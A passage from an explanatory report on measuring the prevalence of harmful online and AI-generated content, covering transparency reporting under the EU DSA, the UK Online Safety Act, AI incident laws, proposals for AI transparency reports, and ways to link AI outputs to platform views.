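Outsiders could settle these disputes most directly by measuring prevalence themselves. In Europe, the Science Feedback study of six platforms, described earlier, came closest. The researchers used their own definition of misleading content, so no platform could lower its result by changing its rules.

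The study's results still can't confirm or refute a platform's own figures, because most of the posts came from keyword searches on chosen topics. If those topics hypothetically accounted for 2% of all TikTok views, the study's figure of about 25% for TikTok would correspond to 0.5% of all views. Sampling error matters less, since a share of 25% among 500 posts from a single country has a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 29%.

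In June 2025, AlgorithmWatch asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act to build a system for detecting nudify tools. X refused, saying the application did not show a connection to the risks the law covers. X had rejected many other requests with identical text, so Marsh concludes that it is a default refusal. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later emailed X's staff, but received no answer. At the end of 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several offences, including failing to give researchers access to public data.

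Other companies were more cooperative. Apple and Google made it fairly easy to get data on their app stores, where the group's early tests suggested that obvious nudify tools were hard to find. Meta offered access through its official tool, but with burdensome conditions, some of which made it harder to report the violations researchers found. Uneven access can distort comparisons between platforms, because a company that refuses access may also have more misuse to find.

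Under the New Mexico judgment, Meta must keep its existing research tools available, and university oversight boards, rather than Meta, will decide which researchers and projects qualify. But the judgment doesn't require Meta to release a random sample of views.

Researchers could avoid relying on the platforms by asking users to record what appears on their own screens. If 1,000 teenagers each recorded 1,000 Instagram views, and Meta's 2021 rate for bullying still applied, the recordings would contain about 550 views of bullying. If these were spread at random, about 42% of the teenagers would have seen at least one. The same data would give both the share of views and the share of people, under one definition and for one age group. But volunteers may not be typical, and a false positive rate of only 0.1% would wrongly count about 1,000 other views as bullying.

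## What laws and regulators ask companies to report

Most reporting laws require companies to count their actions against harmful content, such as removing posts. EU and UK law can also cover views and people reached. The newer AI laws mostly require reports of serious incidents. None of the laws discussed here requires an AI company to publish a generation rate.

### Counts of actions

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to report on their content moderation, once a year for most and twice a year for the largest. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the templates for these reports. Companies report how many government orders and user notices they received and how many measures they took on their own initiative, sorted by type of harm. One type is child sexual abuse material "containing deepfake or similar technology", so the reports can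 show some AI content separately.

Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with eight platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The two should roughly agree, and for Facebook they did, but other platforms' figures differed enormously:

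| Platform | Actions counted | Database | Platform's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Own initiative | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | Own initiative | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | Own initiative | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| Snapchat | After user notices | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |

The database is even less reliable on AI content. X labelled nearly all of its roughly 218,000 records as "synthetic media", while TikTok never used that label. If these labels were accurate, almost everything X acted on would be AI-generated, and nothing TikTok acted on would be.

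Companies must also report the accuracy and recall of their automated moderation. YouTube reported 98.92% accuracy but only 0.15% recall for user content, which is possible when violations are rare. If both figures come from the same test set, about 1.1% of its items broke the rules, and a system that never flagged anything would also have been about 98.9% accurate.

The DSA covers little of what a chatbot does. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai and describes the template as "not always suitable" for such a service. The moderation it reports includes the blocking of links to illegal or prohibited web pages by Anthropic's search provider, at Anthropic's direction. The report mentions Claude's training to refuse harmful requests only as background, because that training protects parts of the service outside the DSA's scope.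 Readers therefore can't use the report to work out how often Claude helps with a scam.

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to four providers of AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. It asked how many user reports the companies had confirmed as breaches of their rules in the previous quarter, and what staff and safety tools they had. eSafety published the answers in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

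Character.AI confirmed 1,527 reports about child sexual exploitation worldwide, and its competitor Chai confirmed eight. Character.AI was more popular, at least among Australian children (5% had used it and 1% had used Chai), but that difference is far too small to explain the gap in reports. Chai's low count may partly reflect weaker reporting, since it had 6.5 trust and safety staff to Character.AI's 37 and has since upgraded its reporting system. Another provider, Chub AI, had no rule that mentioned pornography, so it had no breaches of one to confirm.

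eSafety also asked for the error rates of the companies' detection tools. Character.AI replied that its methods, which included "prevalence testing", did not translate into a single error rate. It may therefore already have estimates of how common harmful chats are, but the published findings don't include any.

As enacted in 2025, California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, requires operators to report from July 2027 how many times a year they referred users to crisis services. Like a count of banned accounts, this figure can rise simply because the chatbot has more users or better detection.

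### Shares of views

Companies must also report exposure prevalence under the DSA template, in a text field on their own moderation that is separate from the spreadsheet of numbers. There they "must set out a measure of exposure to illegal or incompatible content". The European Commission gives the percentage of all views that went to such content as an example. Where applicable, companies must also estimate the content's average views or reach before they acted on it.

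This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a published view share, but companies can choose a different measure of exposure. The field holds at most 5,000 characters, which must also cover the company's detection methods. The instructions don't specify a sampling method or a confidence interval, so two platforms could comply and still publish figures that aren't comparable. The five main analyses by Trujillo and colleagues cover user numbers and moderation records, not these answers.

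The DSA's other duties could fill some of the gaps. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their "systemic risks" every year, including the spread of illegal content. They must consider each risk's severity and probability, but don't have to express the probability as a share of views. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from these platforms to study such risks. In principle, they could ask for a random sample of views, although a platform can object that the data would reveal trade secrets or weaken its security.

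Anthropic says its EU user numbers were "well below" 45 million in the six months to October 2025, so it has fewer duties under the DSA. Researchers therefore can't use this part of the law to request a sample of Claude's replies.

The EU's code of conduct on disinformation includes more reporting on views than the DSA templates do. Its signatories agree to report views of content linked to known manipulation tactics, before and after they act on it. They also agree to help develop "structural indicators" of how common disinformation is across platforms. The Science Feedback study discussed earlier measured such indicators from outside the platforms. But the code is voluntary, and X left it in 2023.

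In the United States, the Constitution limits what states can require companies to report. California's Assembly Bill 587, passed in 2022, would have made large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and other categories, and how often people viewed the posts the companies acted on. X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court found that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express opinions on controversial categories. In a 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce them.

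Some reporting laws may still be lawful under the ruling. A requirement to count confirmed child abuse images is probably easier to defend than a requirement to count disinformation, because it involves less opinion. A state may struggle to require comparable figures for contested harms, because companies would have to use the same definition.

### People who encountered the content

Schedule 8 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* lists what the regulator, Ofcom, can require large services to publish. The list includes three of the measures used here: the "incidence" of illegal content, its "dissemination" and "the number of users who are assumed to have encountered" it. The word "assumed" allows services to estimate this number, which is necessary because no platform can identify everyone who saw illegal content it never found.

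Before Ofcom can require these figures in any year, it must send each company a transparency notice that specifies what to report. According to Deloitte's *Online Safety Act Transparency*, companies can challenge a draft notice on grounds such as cost or feasibility, but the requirements are fixed once Ofcom issues the final one. Ofcom won't accept a DSA report as a substitute. From 2028 it will publish its own summaries comparing the companies.

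There is no public sign yet that Ofcom has asked companies to report prevalence. In April, Ofcom's *Transparency* (2026) invited suggestions for what the notices should cover. Ofcom planned to send drafts after publishing its register of large services, which came out in July. In October it was still telling companies to prepare, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. The first reports are due in 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*.

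The register includes ChatGPT Search, but Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* explains that the extra duties apply only to the search function. Ofcom could therefore ask OpenAI how many people encountered illegal content through ChatGPT's search results. The listing doesn't cover using ChatGPT to write scam messages.

So far, Ofcom's reporting arrangement with X also covers the company's actions. Ofcom (2026) announced in October that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles hate and terror content that users report. Such reports can show whether X responds to complaints, but not how many people saw content that nobody reported.

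Ofcom surveys children about harmful content, so it doesn't depend entirely on companies for data on reach. Most children said they had seen such content within a four-week period. Reed Smith reports that Ofcom found no significant change in the nine months after platforms' duties to protect children began. Ofcom can check companies' future figures against its surveys, although children's idea of harmful content may differ from the legal definition.

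Reach figures also depend on a reliable count of users. Under the DSA, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Trujillo and colleagues found that the figure was still 65% too high after adding every business and foreign tourist to the population. If 1 million Dutch residents saw a harmful video, dividing by 47 million would give a reach of about 2%, but the true share of residents would be nearly 6%.

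### Incidents and bans

Laws written for AI developers focus on rare, severe events. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to track "serious incidents", including through news reports and public databases. They must report an incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute. A report must include who was harmed, how the model was involved and what caused the incident.

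California's Senate Bill 53, also enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. These include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Most scams and fake nude images fall far below that threshold.

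Chinese rules are broader. According to the Future of Life Institute, providers must remove unlawful AI-generated content and report both the content and any misuse by users to the authorities. But these reports don't necessarily lead to published figures.

Incident reports are useful for harms where a single case matters. They can't show how common misuse is, since they cover only cases that someone noticed, traced to a model and judged serious enough to report.

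The EU has instead banned nudify apps. The ban, which Parliament and governments added to the AI Act, began to apply on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It targets the tool, so an app is illegal even if few people see its images, which fits a harm that begins when someone makes the image. But the ban doesn't provide an estimate of how many people still make such images, for example with open-weight models on their own computers.

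### Proposals for AI companies

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed requiring AI companies to publish transparency reports like those of social media platforms. For each kind of harmful output, companies would define it, report how often users encountered it and assess how well their safeguards worked. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the draft AI Act had about a dozen transparency measures for general-purpose models, but none about how people used them.

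They argued that this was feasible because a company would need to check only a small sample of conversations. AI could select the ones worth checking, and people would make the final decisions. That is reasonable for common problems such as bad medical advice, but rare harms would take far more labels, even with the sampling methods described earlier.

For open-weight models, the proposal would put the reporting duty on the companies that host them, since developers can't see private use. Narayanan and Kapoor expected most people to prefer hosted versions because running a model takes hardware and expertise. Even if most do, many of the people who want to hide what they are doing could still run models themselves.

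Three years later, companies publish more about how people use AI but still little about how often they misuse it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations. It found that companies report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. OpenAI is a partial exception because it has published rates for part of ChatGPT's traffic.

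Partnership on AI also warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, such as a method for getting around safeguards. The reason for withholding the total number of harmful replies is less clear, because that number wouldn't help anyone repeat them.

### What each measure rewards

A company can improve any of these figures without reducing harm. For each figure, the table lists the easiest way to do this and a second figure that readers can use to detect it.

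| Published figure | How it can improve without less harm | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement count | Remove many trivial violations, or look for fewer if a low count seems better | Recall on a random sample |
| Generation rate | Add harmless outputs | Number of harmful outputs |
| Exposure prevalence | Get people to view more harmless content | Number of harmful views |
| Reach | Show harmful content repeatedly to the same people | Harmful views per person exposed |
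| Incident count | Investigate less, or interpret "serious" narrowly | Incidents that outsiders find |

Companies can present either a rise or a fall in enforcement counts as progress, because more removals can suggest diligence and fewer can suggest a safer service. US law requires companies to report the child abuse material they find but gives them no general duty to search for it, so a company that doesn't look may have little to report.

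Exposure prevalence gives platforms a good reason to stop harmful posts from spreading. If a platform moves 10,000 fake nude images so far down people's feeds that their views fall by 90%, prevalence falls by about 90% too. But all 10,000 images still exist, and the people depicted may still face blackmail or harassment. The platform also has no influence over how many more images an AI tool produces.

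Legal targets could also discourage careful measurement. Labellers that catch more misuse raise the published prevalence, so a company that expects Ofcom or the press to compare it with competitors may prefer less accurate ones. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring companies that change their labelling method to relabel an old sample with the new one and publish both results. The European Commission partly addresses this by requiring companies to explain changes that affect how they calculate their figures and allowing them to correct earlier reports.

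### Linking outputs to views

Someone has to combine an AI company's records with a platform's to find out what happens to harmful outputs. A few companies have both. Google runs Gemini and YouTube, Meta runs an AI assistant as well as Facebook and Instagram, and Grok and X belong to the same group. These companies could trace harmful images from their own tools to their own platforms, but not elsewhere.

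Other companies would have to cooperate. An AI company could send a platform digital fingerprints of its known harmful images, and the platform could return the total views of any matches. But if the company sent only a small random sample of fingerprints, it could easily miss the few images that got most of the views.

It would be better to start with the views. A platform could draw 1,000 harmful views at random and ask AI companies whether their models had produced the content. If the companies correctly recognised the content in 100 of them, their models' content received at least about 10% of harmful views (8% to 12% allowing for sampling error). The share for all AI content could be higher, because edited images may go unrecognised and some people use open-weight models that leave no company record.

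Matching would require AI companies to keep a fingerprint of everything their systems produce, including in chats that users have deleted. Many users would reasonably object. A match could also reveal who made an anonymous political cartoon, so the companies should exchange only totals or let an independent body do the matching. Cryptographic methods can find the items two lists share without revealing the rest.

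Text is harder to match than images because a user can change a few words, and many people may independently write the same short message. Watermarks and signed metadata can identify the AI system without identifying the user, but much AI content has neither.

Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom has expected relevant services to use fingerprint matching, or something equally effective, to stop people sharing known illegal intimate images, including deepfakes. Reed Smith reports that several services are adopting a shared system called StopNCII. It is meant to block images, but services could also record how many uploads matched and how many views each image had before they found it. These counts would cover only images already on the system's list.

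AI developers have their own agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities related to national security and public safety. It would mostly exclude scams and fake nudes, and it doesn't cover sharing between developers and platforms. Google and Meta both develop AI and run platforms, so they could test the matching on their own services first.
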